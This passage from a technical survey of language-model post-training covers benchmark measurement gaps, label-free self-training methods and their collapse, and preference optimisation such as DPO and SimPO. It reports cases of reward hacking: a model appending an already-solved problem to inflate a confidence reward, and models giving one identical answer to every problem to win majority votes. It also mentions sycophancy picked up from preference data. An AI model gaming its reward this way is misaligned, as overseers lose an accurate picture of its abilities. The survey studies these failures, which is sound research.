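Running more seeds doesn't add questions to a benchmark, so a measured gain can still depend on which questions the benchmark contains. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but lost about one on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such gaps as overfitting, but contamination could also explain this one, since LIMR's starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had probably seen some of the 2024 questions.

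Comparing models question by question gives more information than comparing their total scores on the same test. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026) does this for pairs of checkpoints and reports each score's standard error and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. A trained model might get ten more questions right than its starting model on a 500-question test, a gain of two points. If it gained ten questions and lost none, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it gained 60 and lost 50, the net change is about one standard error (10/√110), and the two points could easily be noise.

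### Equal sampling and other measurement gaps

A fair comparison uses the same number of attempts for both models. A model that solves each problem 20% of the time has a pass@8 of 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Comparing that with the same model's pass@1 would show a 63-point gain without any training. The labels are easy to confuse because avg@32 is the average accuracy of 32 single attempts, so it estimates pass@1, not pass@32.

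Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, name unequal sampling as one of three common faults in reported gains. They ask researchers to plot accuracy against the number of attempts for both the starting and trained models, with at least three seeds. When they retested released models under matched conditions, Open-RS3 scored 30.9% on AIME 2024 instead of the published 46.7%. Some models scored higher than published, including DAPO-Qwen-32B, which did 1.6 points better. These comparisons cover only the trained models' scores, so they show how much the setup matters but not how much each gain shrinks.

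Even with equal sampling, some problems will seem solvable only after training because the starting model was unlucky. Yang gave both models eight attempts at each problem and checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Only about five of these (3.5%) held up after more sampling or a reading of the solutions. Yang therefore also counts the problems that only the starting model solved and subtracts the starting model's score on them.

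The second fault is attempt inflation, where a model scores higher partly because it attempts questions it used to decline. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 200 right. After training, it answers all 1,000 and gets 250 right. Its score rises from 20% to 25%, but its wrong answers rise from 300 to 750. Tu and colleagues propose also reporting how many questions each model leaves unanswered, its accuracy on the questions both models answer, and its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right.

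Their own data provide only limited evidence that reinforcement learning causes attempt inflation. On a test of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered. A version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 76, and a reinforcement-learning model of the same size left 63. Accuracy on shared questions stayed at about 17% for all three. Supervised fine-tuning alone therefore produced nearly the whole drop in unanswered questions.

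The third fault is contamination. Tu and colleagues recommend partial-prompt tests and at least one test set that shows no sign of it.

### Olmo 3 RL-Zero

RL-Zero addresses several of these problems by making the starting model's data public. For its mathematics run, Ettinger and colleagues assembled 13,300 problems from four public collections, merged near-duplicates and removed any that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved in all eight attempts. They chose a simple prompt for each subject based on how often the base model succeeded with it, which makes the starting score less likely to be understated. They also removed requests for boxed answers from the test prompts to match the training prompts.

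The team trained the model with a limit of 16,000 tokens and tested it with 32,000, in line with Yang's rule. Each AIME score came from 32 answers per question. Accuracy rose sharply in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. Pass@32 also rose.

To check for contamination, Ettinger and colleagues repeated the training with random rewards, and no test score improved. They take this as evidence that their filtering worked, but it is fairly weak evidence because Mao and colleagues found that random rewards fail on many checkpoints and sometimes work on problems the model can't have memorised. Researchers can check for contamination more directly by searching the published data.

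In December 2025, Ettinger and colleagues released new RL-Zero models for mathematics and code, trained in longer, more stable runs. These models give other groups a stronger baseline than the base model before reinforcement learning.

### Marin's evaluation policy

Marin, the project behind Snowball, published its evaluation rules in 2026 so that outsiders could audit its claims. Following these rules, Feuer ranked Snowball and similar models on every benchmark and averaged each model's ranks (lower is better). Snowball averaged 8.13 and OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged 8.93. Under the rules' statistical test, a difference in average rank must be at least 4.14 to be significant, so Feuer describes Snowball as at the level of gpt-oss rather than ahead of it.

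Feuer also compared the models after adjusting for training compute. Snowball then had the best average rank, but its lead over the next model was not significant, and Feuer calls the method immature.

A public list of benchmarks makes it harder to report only the favourable ones. But ranks don't show the size of a difference, since a model gets the same rank whether it leads by one point or thirty. To measure a training gain, a group would still need the starting model's actual scores under the same rules.

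### What to report about the starting model

Taken together, the recommendations from these studies suggest a minimum for any paper that claims a gain:

- the exact checkpoint, and what its developer has disclosed about its training data
- the full prompt, the number of worked examples, the stopping rule, the temperature, top-p and the token limit, for both models
- the starting model's score with the best of several prompts, chosen on problems outside the test
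- the answer extractor, how often it finds an answer in the starting model's output, and the result from a second extractor
- how many answers hit the token limit before and after training
- the same number of attempts for both models, with the average and spread over at least ten seeds on small tests
- results on at least one test written after the starting model's training data was collected
- the individual answers from both models and the trained weights, so that others can score them again

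Most of this requires no further reinforcement learning. Anyone can try a new extractor on the saved answers using an ordinary computer, and can use the weights to answer the objection that Chandak and colleagues could not.

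## Self-training without answer labels

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a correct answer or a working test for every training problem, and these become expensive as problems get harder. Self-training methods are meant to replace these answers and tests with something the model can produce itself.

*STaR* (2022), an early method for reasoning, removed the need for worked solutions but still required correct answers. The model sees a few solved examples and writes reasoning for each new question, and a filter keeps the reasoning that reaches the correct answer. When the model fails, it gets the answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there. The model is then trained on both sets with supervised fine-tuning, and the cycle repeats. The starting model must already do better than chance, and the method failed with GPT-2 even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions are also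 a problem, because about half of all blind guesses pass the filter, however poor the reasoning. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

Several methods from 2025 do without the known answers as well.

### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains each model on the test questions without their answers, using the model's own votes as labels. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label, even if it has less than half the votes. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

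Suppose 40% of a model's samples give the correct answer and no wrong answer gets more than 15%. With 64 samples, the vote picks the correct answer about 99% of the time, even if the other 60% are split among four wrong answers. When it does, correct answers get an advantage of about +1.22 and all others about −0.82, the same as with a known label. With eight samples, the same vote is right about 64% of the time.

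If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the wrong answer will be the most common among 64 samples about 92% of the time. It then gets an advantage of +1.11, while the correct answers get −0.90, the same as all the other answers. With a known label, the correct answers would have got +1.53.

Each update also makes the next vote more lopsided. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate where a single vote would lead if training continued until it had nothing left to gain. With a KL penalty of strength β, an answer with probability p would move to

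p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the probability of the popular wrong answer rises from 45% to 69%, and that of the correct answer falls from 30% to 17%. Real updates produce only part of this shift, but if the same answer stays the most popular after each update, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

The method still produced large gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on three mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 31.1 to 54.9. The average rose from 33.8 to 48.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 26.8 to 35.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct gained 10.2 points on MATH-500 but fell from 0.8 to 0 on AIME 2024.

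Part of Qwen's gain probably came from learning to finish an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the middle level. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, which was longer than its answers to the middle level and close to the 3,072-token limit. Its low score on the easiest problems is therefore more likely due to rambling than to a lack of mathematical ability. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, with answers averaging 624 tokens.

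Zuo and colleagues explain the success on hard problems differently. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first votes were right for 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Its wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the voted label and correctly received no reward. But an update can be harmful even when most rewards are right. Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with 17% of the samples, while the correct answer has 5%. Then 78% of the rewards are right, but only wrong answers are rewarded, and the update makes the correct answer less likely.

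To test whether such training corrects mistakes, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the most likely answer stayed the same and its probability rose.

Training on wrong answers could still help with other problems. When the team used votes as labels for 32 problems chosen so that nearly every vote was wrong, scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. As in the experiments with random and incorrect rewards, the model must have gained something other than the answers in its labels.

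### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, doesn't compare final answers at all. It scores each response by self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely:

self-certainty = −(1 / (|o|·|V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(|V|·pᵢⱼ)

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the response, |V| is the vocabulary size, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position scores 0 if every token has probability 0.25, about 0.43 if one has 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and about 2.1 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. GRPO turns these scores into advantages, so the responses in which the model was most confident become more likely.

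Training Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 7,500 MATH problems raised its MATH-500 score from 54.4 to 61.2, while GRPO, which used the correct answers, reached 63.6. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3 to 15.3, while GRPO lowered it to 8.5. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it started that low because it answered the chat-style prompt with repetitive nonsense.

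Both models from other families had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6 to 47.6 on MATH, and OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 30.2 to 37.2. OLMo's programming score rose only from 2.3 to 2.8, so the strong transfer to code did not occur in every family.

A model can learn to exploit a confidence reward. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues scored responses with a frozen copy of the starting model, the model being trained learned, around step 100, to append a problem it had already solved to its responses. This raised its score but ruined its accuracy. Scoring with the current model prevented this in their runs. Qwen2.5-7B drifted into unrelated problems even before training, and the original recipe made this worse, so it needed a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per problem. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions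 whether average self-certainty can sustain improvement, and instead compares responses at several levels of token certainty.

### Letting the model write the problems

Voting and confidence rewards still need a supply of questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and solve programming tasks, and used Python to check the results. The model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples.

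Python runs each proposed program to obtain the true output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results on two runs. The solver earns a reward if its answer passes Python's check. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. For example, the proposer earns 0.75 for a task solved in two of eight attempts and 0.125 for one solved in seven. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks the solver can still sometimes do, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty.

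Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score across code and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 16.0 to 19.2. Qwen coding models with 3 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7 and 13.2 points, respectively.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two models that start from the same base. The Challenger writes questions and is rewarded most when about half of the Solver's answers to a question agree with its most common answer. The Solver trains on the questions, with its most common answer treated as correct. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 on general reasoning. OctoThinker-3B gained 3.65 points on general tests after three rounds, according to the project page. OctoThinker is a Llama model that Wang and colleagues had already mid-trained extensively on mathematics, so its gain is weak evidence about ordinary Llama models.

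Absolute Zero and R-Zero both start without human-written problems, but only Absolute Zero has an outside check on its answers: it runs Python, whose output doesn't depend on how confident the model is. R-Zero takes its labels from a vote among the Solver's own answers. Its Challenger is trained to generate questions the Solver is unsure about, and on those questions the vote is likely to pick the wrong label. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero "ungrounded" for this reason and adds a small number of human examples to the same loop.

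Other methods take their outside signal from text or tools. SPICE, which the same paper uses for comparison, writes questions whose answers come from retrieved documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a question-writer and a solver with a search engine. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps TTRL's vote but first checks the answers with a tool, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes in each round.

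Having a model check its own work falls between these groups. He and colleagues had Qwen3 models solve Countdown puzzles and then judge their own solutions. This worked much better than rewarding low entropy, probably because checking a sum is easier than finding one. He and colleagues class self-checking as an external reward, but the quality of the check still depends on the model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruct version improved with both.

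### How long the gains last

Methods without an outside signal usually improve a model for a while and then make it worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the majority vote among its own answers as the reward signal. On the 17,398 problems of the DAPO dataset, accuracy on other tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and the run reached about 75% of the final performance of training with correct answers. Then the reward jumped while accuracy collapsed, because the model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees a unanimous vote.

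| Starting model | Training problems | Result with majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 17,000 | Collapse around step 1,000 with the most stable settings |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | About 17,000 | Collapse by step 200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 17,000 | Collapse by step 40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 | No collapse in 600 steps |

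The first row comes from Shafayat and colleagues, and the others come from He and colleagues. Step counts from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, so their model peaked after about half a pass through the data. The longest run by He and colleagues lasted about four passes.

He et al. tuned training separately for each of five rewards computed from the model's own outputs, and nearly all settings eventually failed. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses very short, and rewarding low entropy made them repetitive. Performance declined more slowly when the reward was self-certainty or a vote among sampled answers. Sampling more answers makes a vote more reliable, but it also sped up the collapse. Runs with 32 samples per problem failed within 180 steps, while runs with eight lasted a full pass through the training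 data. A KL penalty delayed failure by only about 40 steps.

The damage may not affect all of the model's abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained on votes kept similar scores in programming and general knowledge after their mathematics performance collapsed. Their reasoning stayed largely intact, and they had mainly learned to give a consistent wrong final answer. Rewards for certainty or low entropy affect other tasks more, because they concentrate probability on a small set of tokens.

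Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small validation set to find peak performance. This works, but the validation set needs correct answers, so the method is no longer label-free.

### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Runs with 128 or fewer problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the 32-problem and 512-problem runs with three seeds gave the same outcomes.

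Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, suggests that this happens because all the problems share the model's weights, so some changes, such as a general preference for one number, affect every answer at once. With N problems, each contributes 1/N of the training signal, so its own answer settles slowly. The shared preference receives signal from all of them, so its growth rate doesn't depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives the shared preference more time to dominate before the individual answers settle.

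In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers and the vote uses three samples. If the preferred answer has probability p, the average update to that preference is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

A shared push grows while p is below about 79% and fades above it. Collapse becomes likely once the number of problems exceeds

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F))

Here δ is the size of the initial random push, λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each problem, and F* is the maximum of F, about 0.096. If p starts at 60%, F is 0.048 and the logarithm in the denominator is about 0.70. If p starts at 75%, the logarithm is only about 0.026, so with δ and λ unchanged, the model could train on about 27 times as many problems.

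Ding's simulations matched these predictions. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, but the theory's forecasts of which runs would fail were poorly calibrated. Confidence protects a model from giving every problem the same answer, but a model that is confidently wrong will stay wrong.

### What in the starting model predicts collapse

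He et al. found that earlier training mattered more than most settings. Supervised fine-tuning delayed collapse in both Qwen and Llama. Mathematical training also helped, but larger size did not. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted the 4-billion-parameter version, and the 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker outlasted the 8-billion-parameter one by about 40 steps. Base models had higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner, which fits Ding's theory.

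The team also used collapse to test starting models. They trained seven models on votes, with settings chosen to make them collapse quickly, and recorded when the share of correct rewards fell below 1%. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. The test used about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for ordinary training on all seven.

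The evidence for this test is limited. Three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted between 112 and 195 steps, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. The team says the test outperforms pass@k, but their comparison used the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 on AIME 2024, whereas Kang and colleagues had good results with pass@64 itself. As defined, the test also requires labels, because deciding whether a reward is right requires the correct answer.

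In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained with very few problems, with wrong labels and with rewards they generated themselves. Qwen improved on held-out mathematics and science in all three settings, but Llama generally did not. Although Llama's answers were more varied and it reached full training reward sooner, its written steps often failed to support its final answers. The team found that faithfulness, the degree to which the written steps support the final answer, predicted which models would generalise, while variety alone did not.

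Supervised fine-tuning on explicit reasoning allowed Llama-3.2-3B to improve in all three settings, and continued pre-training on mathematics increased the benefit. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not work. This experiment is better evidence than a comparison of model families because it changes the training of one model, but the reasoning examples reintroduce outside supervision before self-training starts.

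### Comparison with training on correct answers

A fair test of a self-made reward gives the same starting model correct answers and compares the two gains.

| Starting model | Test | Self-made signal | Gain without labels | Gain with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | Majority vote | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | Self-certainty | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | Majority vote | 3.6 | 5.8 |
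| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | Self-certainty | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | MATH | Self-certainty | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code and mathematics | Own tasks, checked by Python | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code and mathematics | Own tasks, checked by Python | 3.2 | 4.5 |

The first five rows come from Zhao, Kang and colleagues and the last two from Zhao, Wu and colleagues. In short runs, rewards derived from the model's own outputs produce most of the gain that training with correct answers does, and nearly all of it on OLMo. Random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B in the Intuitor setup, so training on just any reward does not explain the gains there. The scores are based on one deterministic answer per question, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

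Absolute Zero's headline result looks weaker when the models compared start from the same base. The paper reports a lead of 1.8 points over the best model trained on human-written problems, but its model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder and the other from plain Qwen2.5-7B. Starting from plain Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero scored 46.8, while the other model, trained on 57,000 problems, scored 48.6. Coming that close without any of those problems is still a substantial result, and Python's checks of the answers don't become less reliable as training continues.

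TTRL's gains shrink more. Zuo and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 46.7 on MATH-500 before training, but two other evaluations put it at about 64, so perhaps half of the 36.7-point gain reflects the starting measurement. A stronger baseline is the starting model's majority vote, which also uses the test questions without their answers. In a paper by He and colleagues, this vote scored 50.8 with 1,024 samples, while the model trained with TTRL averaged 68.1 on single attempts. The paper labels the test AIME 2024, but the trained scores match Zuo and colleagues' results on AMC. About 17 points of the 32.5-point gain on AMC remain when measured against the majority vote.

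He and colleagues conclude that the trained model can solve a broader range of problems than the starting model, but beating the starting model's majority vote doesn't establish that. If 20% of the starting model's samples gave the correct answer and 30% gave the same wrong one, the vote would fail on a problem the model could already solve. Only comparing pass@k on held-out questions before and after training would show whether the range had grown.

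## Preference optimisation and its starting model

Many requests, such as one for a polite email, have no single correct answer. Preference optimisation can still train a model on them because it needs only a judgement of which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to the method OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, which was to train a separate reward model and then use reinforcement learning.

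### The DPO loss

For a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(πθ(y_w|x) / πref(y_w|x)) − ln(πθ(y_l|x) / πref(y_l|x)) ] )

πθ(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives to the whole response y, and πref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Each logarithm therefore measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The difference between the two logarithms is the log-ratio margin. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model should move from the reference.

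At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the preferred response about 20 times as likely (a log-ratio of 3) and the rejected one about a seventh as likely (−2), the margin becomes 5. With β = 0.1, σ(0.5) is 0.622 and the loss falls to 0.474. The loss would be the same if the preferred response became a seventh as likely and the rejected one a thousandth as likely, because the loss depends only on the margin. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the model has become more likely to write the preferred response.

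The reference model comes from the reinforcement-learning problem that DPO replaces, which is to maximise a reward r minus β times the model's KL divergence from the reference. The best possible model for that problem is

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β ln(π*/πref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, puts the probability that a judge prefers y_w at σ(r_w − r_l). Substituting the rewards into this formula gives the DPO loss.

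If the reward for y_w is 0.5 higher than the reward for y_l, a judge would prefer y_w 62% of the time. The best model multiplies the reference model's odds of y_w over y_l by e⁵, or about 148, when β = 0.1, but by only 2.7 when β = 0.5. Because the result depends on the reference model's odds, the best model differs between two starting models even when they are trained on the same pairs with the same β, and a response that the reference almost never writes needs a very large reward to become common.

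### Why instruction tuning usually comes first

Rafailov and colleagues assume that the response pairs came from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, and they use that model as both starting point and reference. If that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses, so that the reference is closer to whatever produced the data.

DPO on a raw base model can leave its main faults in place, such as following a question with more questions. Typical preference pairs don't contain such outputs, so the loss never penalises them directly, and the model can reduce the loss just by making the rejected response less likely. SFT trains the model to write a complete reply and then stop.

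A small amount of SFT is often enough before preference optimisation. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 synthetic conversations, and then applied eight preference methods. With 5 to 10% of the conversations, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores, and all of them did much better than when they started from the raw base model.

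ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, combines SFT and preference optimisation in one step and needs no reference model. Its loss adds the SFT loss on the preferred response to a comparison term, −λ ln σ(ln odds(y_w) − ln odds(y_l)). The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. If p is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.25 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 1/3, σ is 0.75 and the comparison term is 0.288λ.

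Running SFT and preference training as separate stages works better than combining them in ORPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judging model to compare responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts for length. ORPO applied directly to the Llama 3.1 8B base model won 14.8% of comparisons. SFT followed by ORPO's comparison term alone won 24.1%, and SFT followed by DPO won 23.4%. Both stages used the same dataset, so the extra stage added no new text. Keeping ORPO's imitation term in the second stage gave a win rate of only 13.4%, so more imitation can't explain the gain.

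### Base and instruct designs

Hugging Face built Zephyr, released in 2023, by fine-tuning the Mistral 7B base model on UltraChat. It then trained the model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with ranked responses from many models. Many later papers followed the same pattern.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used this pipeline for half of their experiments and released instruct models for the other half. SimPO drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token:

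L = −ln σ( (β/|y_w|) ln πθ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) ln πθ(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the margin by which the preferred response should outscore the rejected one. Without the division by length, the model learned to write long, repetitive text.

In the base design, the team fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, then trained them on UltraFeedback's own preference pairs. In the instruct design, they started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These models generated five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM, a small ranking model, chose the best and worst. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

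| Method | Mistral, base design | Mistral, instruct design | Llama 3, base design | Llama 3, instruct design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| ORPO, after SFT | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

The base design makes a gain easier to explain because every step between the public base model and the result is known. Another group can change the SFT data and check whether SimPO still beats DPO. However, the pre-training data of Mistral and Llama remain undisclosed, and the win rates are low enough that a method might be correcting faults that a better SFT stage would have removed.

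The instruct design tests whether a method still helps a model that people might use, but not whether the method would work without the developer's earlier training. Meng and colleagues did not know whether the released models had been through SFT alone or a full round of preference training as well. DPO's 14-point gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct could therefore come from repeating preference training that Meta had already done. The new pairs also come from the model's own outputs, so they reproduce its tendencies, including its refusals.

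DPO gained 12.0 points on Llama 3 in the base design and 14.3 in the instruct design. Comparing these gains can't isolate the effect of the starting model, because the source of the preference pairs also differs between the designs.

### Where the response pairs come from

Tulu 3's preference data covers 271,000 prompts, with most responses sampled from other models, such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. GPT-4o scored the responses. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one and a lower-scoring response became the rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's scoring at about $10,000.

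Pairs can instead come from the model being trained. They then cover mistakes the model actually makes, but the preferred response can't be better than its best attempt. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources on three starting models, with the same prompts and with PairRM ranking both sets. The figures are AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Pairs from other models | Pairs from the model itself |
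|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own pairs as from other models' pairs, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own. But after one round on other models' pairs, Zephyr did much better with its own, reaching 33.3% compared with 23.8% for a second round on other models' pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied responses, to learn what judges like, and later needs high-quality ones. Length may also have helped, since Zephyr's responses more than doubled in length after training on other models' pairs, and AlpacaEval's length adjustment may not fully correct for this. The results show that "on-policy data is better" is not a safe general rule, but the three models differ in size, data and earlier training,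 so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains the results.

**Self-rewarding training** also removes the outside judge, a role PairRM filled in the comparison above. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 70B in 2024. The model writes new prompts, answers each several times and scores the answers. DPO then trains it on the best and worst answers, and the improved model repeats the process. The method has the same weakness as majority voting in self-training, because a model that consistently overrates a certain kind of answer will train itself to produce more answers of that kind.

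**Strong-weak pairs** need no judge. The preferred response comes from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model, on the assumption that the larger model is usually better. Geng and colleagues showed that these pairs can improve a model even when it is already stronger than the "strong" model. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as, or better than, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained two Llama models on the rest. DPO on the pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight tests from 63.9 to 64.5, whereas SFT on the preferred responses lowered it to 56.1.

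A simpler experiment shows why this can work. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both responses had three, DPO changed almost nothing. DPO had trained the model to use more headings, but the pairs set no limit on the number.

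Geng and colleagues replaced Tulu 3's preference data with pairs in which a response from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was preferred over one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. A model trained on these pairs from the same SFT checkpoint as Tulu 3 matched Tulu 3 on average across 11 benchmarks. Generating the responses took about 6% of the computation used for the original data.

The Qwen3 pairs that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 come from models with a much wider gap in size, at 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Such pairs may also teach unwanted differences between the two models that produced them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with the user from pairs unrelated to agreement. Its experiments included training Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint on Olmo 3 Instruct's preference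 data, and on new pairs from the same two sizes of Qwen3.

### Base models for reward models

A reward model learns from preference pairs to score responses. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs, had started from a Llama 3 model.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether other models were better starting points than Llama. They trained reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same small dataset and tuning the learning rate for each. Replacing Llama with the best model of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3 to 14% in relative terms. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently beat their Llama counterparts.

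The amount of post-training mattered as much as the model family. A reward model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 72.9. Reward models built on Tulu 3's checkpoints, which were trained from the same base, scored 84.2 after SFT, 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after RLVR. The SFT checkpoint was therefore a better starting point for a reward model than the fully post-trained one. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the later stages weaken some abilities while fitting the model to human preferences, but they had checkpoints from every stage for only one model.

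General benchmark scores were a poor guide to choosing a starting model. Scores on several benchmarks correlated with RewardBench scores at 0.8 or more across all 40 models, but few of the top models were the same. Combining four benchmarks with the parameter count worked better. The study evaluated the reward models only on RewardBench, so it doesn't show that a 14% better reward model would train a better chat model.

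### Rewarding chat and mathematics

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, applied PPO to Qwen3-4B-Base without SFT, varying the prompts and the reward separately. Each run used 5,000 competition mathematics problems, web questions on many subjects, or chat requests from UltraFeedback. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a reference, or from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that did not use a reference answer.

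| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard (chat) |
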